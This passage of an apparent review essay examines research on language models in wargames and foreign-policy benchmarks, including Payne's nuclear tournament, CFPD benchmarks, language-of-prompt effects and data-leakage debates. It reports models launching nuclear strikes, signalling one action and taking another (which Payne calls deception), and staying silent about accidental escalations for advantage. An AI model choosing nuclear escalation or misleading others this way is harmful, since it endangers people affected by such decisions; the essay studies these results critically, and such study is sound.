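Claude showed a different kind of restraint in a scenario designed to produce fear. It was told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that the side that struck first would probably survive. Claude noted that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a false report could start the war it wanted to prevent. It first chose to return to pre-crisis positions. On the fourth turn it described the situation as a possible "security dilemma spiral" and de-escalated. Its opponent, Gemini, also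 de-escalated, but Claude later increased the pressure and won.

Gemini deliberately started a nuclear war in the same first-strike scenario. It took the warning literally and argued that GPT-5.2 was hiding its final preparations. A realist can explain this attack by fear, and could have predicted it from the prompt. Claude's choice is harder to explain by fear, because Claude received the same prompt and had the same reason to be afraid.

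The models observed some limits even in some violent games. Claude repeatedly threatened to destroy cities but never chose to. GPT-5.2 described its choice of 725 as several strikes on military targets that avoided population centres. These limits still allowed nuclear attacks, and the accident that followed GPT-5.2's choice escalated it to strategic war.

### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2's highest action in each game had a median of 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The next table gives the range of these peaks in each scenario.

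| Scenario | Deadline | GPT-5.2's highest action |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance credibility | None | 125–250 |
| Rising and declining powers | None | 175–450 |
| Race for minerals | 15 turns | 450–725 |
| Military standoff | 12 turns | 850–950 |
| Survival of the regime | 20 turns | 725–1,000 |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 turns | 950–1,000 |

Accidents exaggerate the increase slightly. GPT-5.2 played two games in each deadline scenario, so the ranges give all eight of its peaks. If the two accidental values of 1,000 are replaced with the actions it chose, the median falls from 900 to about 790. (This assumes that it chose the other peaks itself.)

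A more serious problem is that Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without deadlines. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming prompts. The first-strike prompt included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". The regime prompt mentioned the nuclear taboo and then said that all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

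The race for minerals better shows the effect of a deadline alone, because its prompt was about mining permits and did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2's peaks in that scenario were the lowest of any with a deadline, but they were at least as high as its highest peak without one. Payne also quotes GPT-5.2 from turn 40 of a minerals game, long after the usual deadline, when it was losing territory and its stated aim was still to avoid using nuclear weapons. So a deadline probably made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, but by less than the rise from 175 to 900 suggests.

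The rules make such behaviour rational for a player that is losing. Suppose that escalating on the last turn gives it a chance p of a victory worth V, and a chance r of a catastrophe that costs C. If holding back means certain defeat, worth nothing, escalating is worthwhile when

pV > rC

The game's scoring deducts nothing for destroyed cities, so C is zero for a player that cares only about winning. Any chance of victory then justifies the risk. GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly on the last turn of another minerals game. It recognised that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

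The deadline works differently from the known last round in Chupilkin's game because it leaves the losing side no time to recover. It also affected fewer models. Only GPT-5.2 changed much under deadlines. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

The change in GPT-5.2 also affected who won. Claude won all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. Claude had often interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. In one standoff, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

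### Signals, threats and accidents

Payne describes the models as skilled deceivers because their actions often differed from their signals. Actions were within 50 points of signals in 75% of GPT-5.2's turns, 72% of Claude's and 50% of Gemini's. Claude's actions matched its signals in 84% of cases below 200 points, but between 200 and 500 points, 70% of its actions exceeded its signals. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later.

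The scale produces part of this pattern. Most conventional actions are 10 points apart, so a state could announce artillery exchanges (60), launch an all-out conventional war (100) and still count as having kept its word. Most neighbouring nuclear actions are more than 50 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting turns by the action taken also contributes, because unusually aggressive actions are more likely than others to exceed what a model announced.

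Accidents may add to the apparent deception. The published rates imply that models exceeded their signals by 50 points or more about 105 times, and accidents happened on 46 turns. Payne's record of actions appears to include accidents, so they could account for up to 44% of these cases. For example, GPT-5.2's supposed surprise attack in the regime scenario appears as a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000, but the model had chosen 725 and an accident raised it to 1,000.

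The signals were also a poor way to mislead a rival about the current turn. According to the detailed rules in Payne's appendix, the rival saw a signal only on the following turn, together with the action, although another passage describes signals as communication within the turn. As in Chupilkin's game, the signals came too late to reassure an opponent before it acted, so the tournament cannot test Mearsheimer's claim about communication.

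Although the prompts asked the models to consider revealing accidents, no model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. Some treated silence as an advantage because it might make them seem more willing to take risks. Their rivals usually responded to accidents as if they were deliberate. Realists expect something close to this when intentions are uncertain, but here it resulted partly from the models' choice not to clarify their intentions.

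Payne also finds that nuclear weapons rarely deterred opponents. After an action of 450 or higher, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases. Actions that ended the game had no next turn, so this count excludes the most successful attacks. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 conditional threats, a slightly higher rate. Payne does not compare this rate with turns that followed no threat, so it is unclear whether threats had any effect.

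### How much the rules produced

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of choices). Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in.

The rules are a simpler explanation. Territory goes to the state that escalates further, so a concession always loses more territory than returning to pre-crisis positions would against the same opposing action. Conceding could help only by reducing damage to the state's forces or persuading the rival to hold back later. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would encourage challengers or cause allies to defect. A model playing to win therefore has little reason to concede.

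The program's rule for calculating territory also weakens Payne's conclusions about realism. Under that rule, a state that holds back while its rival escalates must lose territory. Payne argues that GPT-5.2's losses when there was no deadline confirm Mearsheimer's prediction that rivals exploit restraint, but the tournament could hardly have contradicted that prediction.

Payne also sees a challenge to Waltz's structural realism in some games that GPT-5.2 lost despite having stronger nuclear forces. But the program mainly rewarded the more aggressive choice, so military superiority could have little effect on who won. Waltz's theory also explains recurring rivalry among states and does not predict the winner of each crisis. The large differences between models in the same scenario are a better challenge to the theory, because the rules did not require them.

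Role descriptions shaped what the models said about themselves. Beta's leader was described as unpredictable, with an "intuitive with bravado" decision-making style, and Gemini used nearly the same words to explain its strategy as Beta. Payne replies that every model played both states and kept its distinctive behaviour. This is a reasonable argument that the roles do not explain the differences between models, but it does not show how aggressive any of them would be without such a role.

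### Simulations of historical and current disputes

In 2023, Wenyue Hua and colleagues presented WarAgent, which used language models to play the countries involved in the two world wars and in China's Warring States period. Simulations of this kind can test whether war still follows when its trigger changes. If it does, that would favour structural explanations over those based on a single event or leader. Structural explanations would be weakened if a small change prevented the war. However, a model may reproduce how the original war began from its training data.

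Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, studied the United States' attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a current dispute inside an alliance. Eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. Four of the eight available actions counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance.

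Their theory begins with a two-player game that has the following payoffs, with the United States first:

| | Denmark accepts | Denmark resists |
|---|---|---|
| United States offers partnership | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| United States applies pressure | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better by applying pressure whatever Denmark does, and Denmark's best response is to accept. This resembles the realist expectation that a strong state will coerce a weak one if nobody stops it. But only 10.7% of actions were escalatory in the English-language simulations with neutral wording.

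This may not contradict the prediction, because the figure combines all six roles. If the United States had escalated in 64% of its actions and the other states had never escalated, the overall rate would be the same. A proper test would compare the model playing the United States with those playing the other states.

Escalation rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented coercion by the United States as a real possibility. All eight models became more aggressive, but by very different amounts. On an index that combines escalation, broken commitments and violations of norms, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.061 under neutral wording to 0.077, while Kimi K2.6 rose from 0.065 to 0.248. A model's score under neutral wording therefore did not predict how much more aggressive it would become.

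Some of the games involved no language model, which makes the results less reliable. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of their 3,615 game files as mock runs generated by a program. All the confirmed real games were in English, but the English sample of 2,572 games also included 317 mock runs and 70 games of uncertain origin. If these 387 games were spread evenly across the prompts, they could explain at most about 15 points of the 18-point rise. Real models would then have produced some of the rise, but how much is uncertain.

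The escalation rate was 10.9% when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, practically the same as with neutral wording. This shows that models seldom escalated when the prompt emphasised law, but it doesn't establish Adl and Williams's conclusion that legal language can counteract coercive framing. A fourth version, called "mixed", presumably combined the legal and coercive wording. The published averages imply that about a quarter of actions in that version were escalatory, if the sample was divided roughly equally between the study's two descriptions of Russia. Legal language may therefore have done little to reduce escalation when the prompt also contained coercive wording.

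One of those two descriptions gave Russia an ordinary role, and the other made it a spoiler that benefits from division in NATO. The researchers expected a spoiler to increase escalation, but the escalation rate was 16.1% with a spoiler and 22.2% without one. They suggest that Russia's behaviour encouraged the others to show restraint and appeal to institutions. This looks like evidence against the realist warning about a single aggressor, but realists also expect states to put aside their quarrels when they face a common enemy. Testing between these predictions would require measuring whether the allies directed less pressure at each other and more at Russia.

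## Comparisons with human experts and attempts to reduce escalation

An escalation rate is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same situation. Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne included human players, so their results cannot show whether the models were more warlike than the officials they stood in for. Other researchers have given people and language models the same crisis. Some have also tested how much a model's choices change when only the wording or language of the prompt changes.

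### Security experts in a Taiwan Strait crisis

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 107 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and divided them into 21 teams. Each team advised the US president during a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels. In the first of two moves, the team recommended when to fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, whatever the team had recommended, and in the second move the team planned a response.

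GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played whole teams of six, usually by writing out the team's discussion. The researchers ran 80 games per configuration and compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 13 actions, and GPT-4 did not on 8. This is a loose standard of agreement because there were only 21 human teams. If the experts chose an action about half the time, a model's rate could differ by some 20 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant.

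In the first move, the models relied more on the AI weapon than the experts did. GPT-3.5 favoured letting it fire automatically, while GPT-4 favoured letting it pick targets for a person to fire on. But both chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts. In the second move, neither model was clearly more aggressive than the experts, and both had a stronger preference for raising arms production and offering China economic incentives.

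The experts were not especially peaceful either. On a measure that subtracts de-escalatory actions from aggressive ones, models that stated a decision directly were less aggressive than the human teams. Writing out a discussion first made them more aggressive and brought them closer to the human level. (The measure is crude, since 12 of the 14 actions in the second move count as aggressive, including defending and gathering foreign intelligence.)

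Some briefings included orders from the president to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Despite the instruction to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of 100 with these orders than without them. GPT-4 became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire.

Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed with one another, and Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were inadequate at representing players' backgrounds. The result shows a failure of role-play and is little evidence of how real pacifists would have behaved, so its apparent support for the structural realist view that character matters little is weak.

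### Students and six newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of MBA students at American universities rather than with experts. The scenarios covered the Arctic, the Middle East, tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan, and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, every country or organisation chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which a model chose the same action as the students.

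| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 26 |
| Mistral 3 | 48 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 25 | 23 |

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models decide much as people do at first and diverge as a crisis develops. But some of the drop in agreement occurs because the wildfire scenario, which produced the highest agreement, had no second round and so raised only the first-round figures. Gemini matched the students in 34 of the 63 first-round decisions. If it matched them in all 18 wildfire decisions, it matched them in only 16 of the other 45, compared with 15 of 45 in the second round. Its actual wildfire score was probably lower, but comparing the two rounds still exaggerates the divergence.

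The students also discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. The prompt printed in the paper requires a model to decide for every actor in both rounds in a single reply, so in the second round the models could not respond to what the students had done and were reacting to different events. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time, which is about the range of the second-round scores.

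The severity of actions rose between rounds for all six models and for the students. For the models, the rise probably reflects how they expect a crisis to unfold, or which options the second round offered. It cannot be a spiral of mistrust, because a single model chose every country's actions and so had no rival whose intentions it had to guess.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the models' explanations by school of thought. Appeals to stability, deterrence, uncertainty and reputation counted as realist, appeals to cooperation and legal rules as liberal, and appeals to democracy or humanitarian protection as constructivist (Wendt's school). "Strategic stability and de-escalation" was the main argument in 34–38% of explanations, economic interest in 17–21%, and multilateral cooperation in 12–16%.

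Solopova and colleagues use these arguments to place all six models on the cooperative side of their scale. Their categories fit this conclusion poorly, because they class the two most common arguments, which make up about half of the total, as strategic. The largest category is also the least informative, because it combines deterrence and the balance of power with de-escalation. It could include both a realist's argument for arming and a diplomat's argument for calming things down, so the sorting does not establish that the models reason like either.

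### Single decisions without an opponent

Benchmarks can cover many more situations than wargames because each question requires only one decision. The think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI have built two on foreign policy. For the first, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios, inserted different countries to make 66,473 questions, and tested seven models on them.

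GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended escalation least, while Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended it most. When a threat of force was also an option, Llama 3.1 8B chose to use force 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), adds DeepSeek V3 to the more escalatory group.

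A quarter of the scenarios tested ideas from realism. In each, the models chose whether a state should balance against a rising power or do something else, such as side with it, leave the problem to others, or maximise its own power. All seven models mostly recommended balancing, which is closer to defensive than to offensive realism. But the format favoured balancing, because it was one of the two options in every question, while each alternative appeared in only some.

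The second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers nuclear policy. It gave eight models 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios, five times each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Models chose a nuclear option in between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of responses, and nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

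In other scenarios, the models advised on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, and every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. Realists would expect some insecure states to want nuclear weapons, so this advice follows the norm against proliferation more than the logic of self-help. The models were less cooperative on arms control, where GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate in 72% of responses and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69%.

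Many answers changed when the researchers repeated a prompt. The answers were the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and 24% of prompts received both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that five older models were also inconsistent in their open-ended answers. Running only one game per scenario can therefore misrepresent how a model behaves.

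Even a stable answer would provide little evidence about anarchy, because realism is a theory of how actors interact. In terms of the Stag Hunt, a benchmark can record a model's preference for the stag, but there is no second player whose cooperation is uncertain. The model also does not bear the losses of the state it advises.

Single-decision rates are also a poor guide to outcomes. Suppose two states face ten decisions each and choose a nuclear option 8% of the time, independently of each other. At least one will do so in 81% of crises. If the rate is 23%, the figure is above 99%. A nearly threefold difference in the benchmark would therefore hardly show in the outcomes of long crises. In practice the rates would not stay fixed, because a threat can provoke the other side or make it back down. A test of the security dilemma has to observe this reaction.

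### The country named in the prompt

In the first benchmark, models tended to give China and Russia less escalatory advice than they gave the United States and Britain. When given only two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B advised both Western countries to use force more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the difference to training data, but the benchmark did not test this explanation.

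The pattern did not hold for nuclear weapons. On average, the models in the second benchmark chose nuclear options least often when advising the United States (10%) and most often when advising North Korea (31%). Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may be strategically appropriate. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and models advising China often cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A country's name implies facts about its forces, neighbours and doctrine, so changing the name can change the strategic situation to which a model responds.

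A small, informal test by the commentator Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, is harder to explain this way. In the test, an enemy missile is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it is a strike that kills 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 trials when the civilians on the other side were American, 13 when they were French, 21 when they came from a fictional country, and 27 when they were Chinese. It struck in 10 of 12 trials when it played the United States against China, and in none when it played China against the United States.

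The threat, the options and the number of deaths were the same each time, so the material situation cannot explain the difference. The effect is also specific to certain models. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker effect and Claude Opus 5.5 showed none, while Grok, Mistral, GPT and Kimi usually struck regardless of the victims' nationality.

### Prompts and settings that reduce escalation

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, regard the source of escalation as still unknown. Changing one instruction at a time can help to locate it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, did this with the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' wargame. They either lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, or added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. A small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight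 nations, with ten runs per condition.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The research summary included the point that adversaries may see offensive capabilities as threatening, which is close to a definition of the security dilemma, but it had little effect on the model. Asking the model to write privately about de-escalation before acting had the largest effect, reducing nuclear actions from roughly six across the ten baseline games to none. The temperature result suggests that part of the original escalation was noise, because a model that keeps to its most probable output chooses rare, drastic actions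 less often.

The crises still grew worse over time with the de-escalation prompt. The score on the final day was 6.5, more than twice the average for the whole game, though lower than the baseline's 11.1. A language model also wrote the daily account of events that the nations responded to, and some of the hostility may have come from that model. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the dangers of wargames in which a model's words determine what has happened.

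Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence from one small model is weak support for that conclusion, even though they chose the model as a hard test because it had little safety training. Matlin, by contrast, argues that no such wargame should inform policy without an auditable case for its safety.

The test also leaves out the situation that worries realists most, in which one state shows restraint and its rivals do not. All eight nations received the same calming prompt, and the researchers did not measure whether nations achieved their goals. A prompt that works when every nation has it may leave a nation open to exploitation if its rivals do not have it.

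### Prompting in Japanese

The language of a prompt can change a model's choice as much as an explicit request for caution. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise Alpha, the only nuclear power in a contest with Beta over a resource. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model decides only the last. A nuclear launch eliminates Beta and wins immediately, with no chance of retaliation. The prompt includes nothing about civilians or morality. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which each model launched, in English and then in Japanese.

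| Model | Alpha losing | Alpha level | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 → 97 | 88 → 97 | 79 → 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
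| Qwen3-Max | 100 → 93 | 100 → 87 | 100 → 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 → 93 | 83 → 93 | 100 → 87 |

The three Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese than in English in at least one situation, but the other five models did not. Four of those five launched almost every time in English, so they had little existing caution for Japanese to strengthen. Gemini Flash 3 sometimes held back in English but launched at least as often in Japanese. Other languages sometimes made launches more frequent. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in every French and Portuguese run, compared with about half of the English runs.

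Touchent then told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in when Alpha was far ahead. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. The reasoning language therefore mattered more than the prompt language, and a poor translation of the prompt cannot explain the drop from 93% to 37%. However, the seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, about as large a change as switching the reasoning to Japanese.

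Sonnet wrote more about civilians and moral consequences when it reasoned in Japanese. Even in English, it launched in only 1 of the 13 runs where it used such words, compared with 11 of the 17 where it did not. The words may have influenced the decision or merely accompanied it.

In the Japanese examples that Touchent prints, the cautious models hold back from a nuclear launch but still advise full-scale conventional war. The strategic situation also still had some influence. In Japanese, Sonnet never launched when far ahead, but launched in 17% of runs when level and 90% when losing.

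### Whether selection would remove these differences

Structure alone does not determine what these models do. With the same weapons, rival and rules, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs in one language and 17% in another. GPT-4o attacked less in survival trials that included one sentence about a game, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

Structural realists can reply that Waltz expects competition to punish states that respond badly to their situation, but does not expect all states to respond alike. These experiments applied no such competitive pressure, since a model that held back and lost was just as likely to hold back in the next run. The tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros did apply it, and they eliminated GPT-4o mini when matches were short.

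A calculation based on the launch rates of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates how selection could work. Suppose half of a population of agents decides as Opus did in English and the other half as it did in Japanese. The agents repeatedly face the crisis in which Alpha is losing, and only those that launch survive. The English half survives each crisis 90% of the time and the Japanese half 43%. After three crises, 90% of the survivors would be agents that reason in English, and the population's launch rate would have risen from 67% to 85%.

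Selection favours launching here only because Beta cannot retaliate. If Beta could, or if other states united against whoever used nuclear weapons first, the cautious agents might survive instead. An experimenter could test this in the wargame of Rivera and colleagues by giving the de-escalation prompt to only some nations and letting unsuccessful nations copy the instructions of successful ones.

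## Whether language models repeat realist theory learned from text

When Chupilkin added a third agent to the security dilemma, more games ended in war, and the agents' explanations shifted to pre-emption and vulnerability. Waltz could have predicted this, but the models were very probably trained on his work or summaries of it, and may have acted as he predicts because the prediction was in their training text.

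This is the training-data confound. A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | agents respond to the situation) / P(result | agents repeat the theory)

When the situation and realist theory both favour attack, an attack is about equally likely whether the model is responding to the situation or repeating the theory, so observing one hardly changes the odds between these explanations. An experiment can separate them only if they predict different behaviour. Chupilkin accepts that the agents' behaviour reflects their training data and prompts, and does not claim that the results apply to states.

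Results that contradict realism are less likely to come from repeating realist theory. A model repeating that theory would have attacked, so Sonnet was not repeating it in its 20 peaceful baseline games. It could still have been repeating other ideas from its training data, which also include decades of writing in praise of tit for tat.

### Recognition, absorption and role-play

Text can influence a model's choices in at least three ways, and each calls for a different test:

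- Recognition: the model identifies the experiment, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or Sugarscape, and gives the answer it associates with it. Disguising the experiment should then change what it does.
- Absorption: the model identifies no particular experiment, but has learned from books, news and military doctrine how crises usually go. A disguise will not help while the scenario is still a crisis. Only different training text would.
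- Role-play: the prompt casts the model as a hawkish leader or a player who must win, and the model acts the part. A different prompt should then change its behaviour.

Earlier experiments gave models many cues to play a role, such as the instruction to "achieve world domination" in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. How a question is framed can even affect whether a model answers at all. When Touchent asked directly about using nuclear weapons, several models refused to answer, particularly Claude Sonnet, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

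### The dispute over data leakage

The most detailed argument about recognition concerns conventions rather than war. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported that populations of language models spontaneously developed shared conventions. Their agents played the naming game, in which two agents drawn at random each pick a word. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Whole populations settled on one word, although each agent knew only its own encounters.

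Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, reply that the models may have already learned from text how such games end. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked each one, ten times, whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would turn out. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful word. Fewer, though still many, predicted the final convergence. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a population has invented a convention or is reproducing what it learned about conventions from text.

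Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a familiar game would solve the problem, since a model can recognise its structure behind unfamiliar symbols. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, make the same point about simulations of past events, where models may infer the event even after researchers remove the identifying details. Barrie and Törnberg propose using a completely new game. Such a game would be hard to design, because it must also capture something true and interesting about human behaviour.

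Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, also asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. Sticking to the first word that works is the best strategy in a two-player game, but in a population it would prevent consensus, because different pairs would stick to different words. The agents therefore reached consensus by departing from the advice they gave when asked. Agents following a memorised ending would also have kept an established convention, but small committed groups could overturn one, and populations of Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned one without any such group.

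Their more general objection is that a model can recognise a game and still respond to the prompt it is given. This seems right. Barrie and Törnberg asked their questions outside the game, so their test shows what the models have learned but not whether that affected their play.

The reply is weaker for experiments on conflict. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game because any word works as well as any other, so there is no correct answer to recall. They concede that leakage may spoil experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the published literature as the basis for their choices. A security dilemma with a known last round also has a famous answer, which Chupilkin's agents often cited.

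### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measures how often language models recognise what a simulation is studying. The researchers collected 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They showed the instructions for each simulation to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and asked what the simulation was about. An answer counted as recognition only if it named the phenomenon under study and described how it works. The models met this standard in 65.2% of cases.

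A simulation passed the test if fewer than three of the six models recognised it. Of the strategic games and social dilemmas that the researchers could judge, 17.3% passed (14 of 81, inferred from the published percentages). Only 2 of 19 studies of public goods and shared resources passed, compared with 7 of 8 studies of open-ended agent societies. Towns like those in *Emergence World* may therefore be harder for models to recognise than a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, though eight studies is a very small sample.

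In an earlier pilot with older models, the recognition rate was 50.8%. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot covered a different set of 39 papers, so part of the increase may come from the choice of papers.

*The PIMMUR Principles* gives the survival study by Masumori and Ikegami as an example of a study whose set-up, Sugarscape, is so famous that models can easily recognise it. But recognising Sugarscape would not necessarily make agents more violent, since GPT-4o attacked less often in the survival study when the prompt called the world a game.

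The researchers then reran five published simulations with the suspected flaws removed. The one closest to international relations tests social balance, the idea that people settle into stable patterns of friendship and hostility in which the enemy of an enemy is a friend. The original prompt told agents who was friendly or hostile to whom and asked how they would change their own ties. In the new version, agents talked in groups of three and had to infer the relationships from the conversation. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

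Separate tests of each change suggest that much of the original result came from agents recognizing the theory. Letting agents interact made almost no difference by itself, giving them varied profiles lowered the share by 14 percentage points, and concealing the purpose lowered it by 26. When the purpose was obvious, agents often cited the theory by name in their reasoning, which Barrie and Törnberg's questions could not have shown. In the disguised version, an agent whose two friends were enemies of each other usually stayed friends with both.

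The size of the effect is less certain, because the labels that revealed the theory also identified each friend's enemies, and an agent needs that information to take sides. The original figure is also less impressive than it looks, because if three mutual ties were friendly or hostile at random, five of the eight possible patterns (62.5%) would count as balanced.

Another rerun, of a fake news simulation, illustrates role-play. The agents had originally been told that people exhibit confirmation bias and that the agents should too. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Across all the simulations, the six models classified 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents towards the expected result, although their classifications agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

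### Does the literature on strategy favour escalation?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026), who study nuclear policy and wargames, respond to the alarm over Payne's nuclear tournament. In their view, models should be expected to escalate often because they absorbed the available writing about nuclear war in training.

They give several reasons. The classic authors, such as Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn, Bernard Brodie and Robert Jervis, wrote about threats, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargames usually begin when leaders are already considering nuclear use. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after a few strikes, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. Officials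 discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in training data.

Panda and Reddie call this "a plausible explanation" but do not test it. An earlier result fits the explanation poorly. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Payne gave models choices between safer and riskier options in civilian and geopolitical settings. Like people, the models took more risks when facing losses, but the language of statecraft weakened this tendency. In three English-language geopolitical scenarios, they chose to escalate in one of more than 700 decisions. Payne suggests that words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" lead a model to act as a responsible statesman.

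The training data presumably included the literature on strategy in both cases, yet nuclear threats were routine in Payne's later tournament. The tournament's rules rewarded escalation, which may explain the threats better than the literature does. The models and options also changed between the two studies, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. Panda and Reddie would expect GPT-4-Base's nuclear attacks in the wargame of Rivera and colleagues, because the model lacked the usual later training. But it once explained a full nuclear attack by saying "I just want to have peace in the world", which bears little resemblance to Schelling's work.

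Touchent's experiment is better evidence that associations learned from text can matter, because it changed the language but kept the payoffs the same. Touchent attributes some models' caution in Japanese to the language's vocabulary. The prefix *hibaku*, "irradiated by the bomb", forms single words for the people, pianos, streetcars and buildings that survived the bombings. Several of these words have articles in the Japanese Wikipedia but not in the English one.

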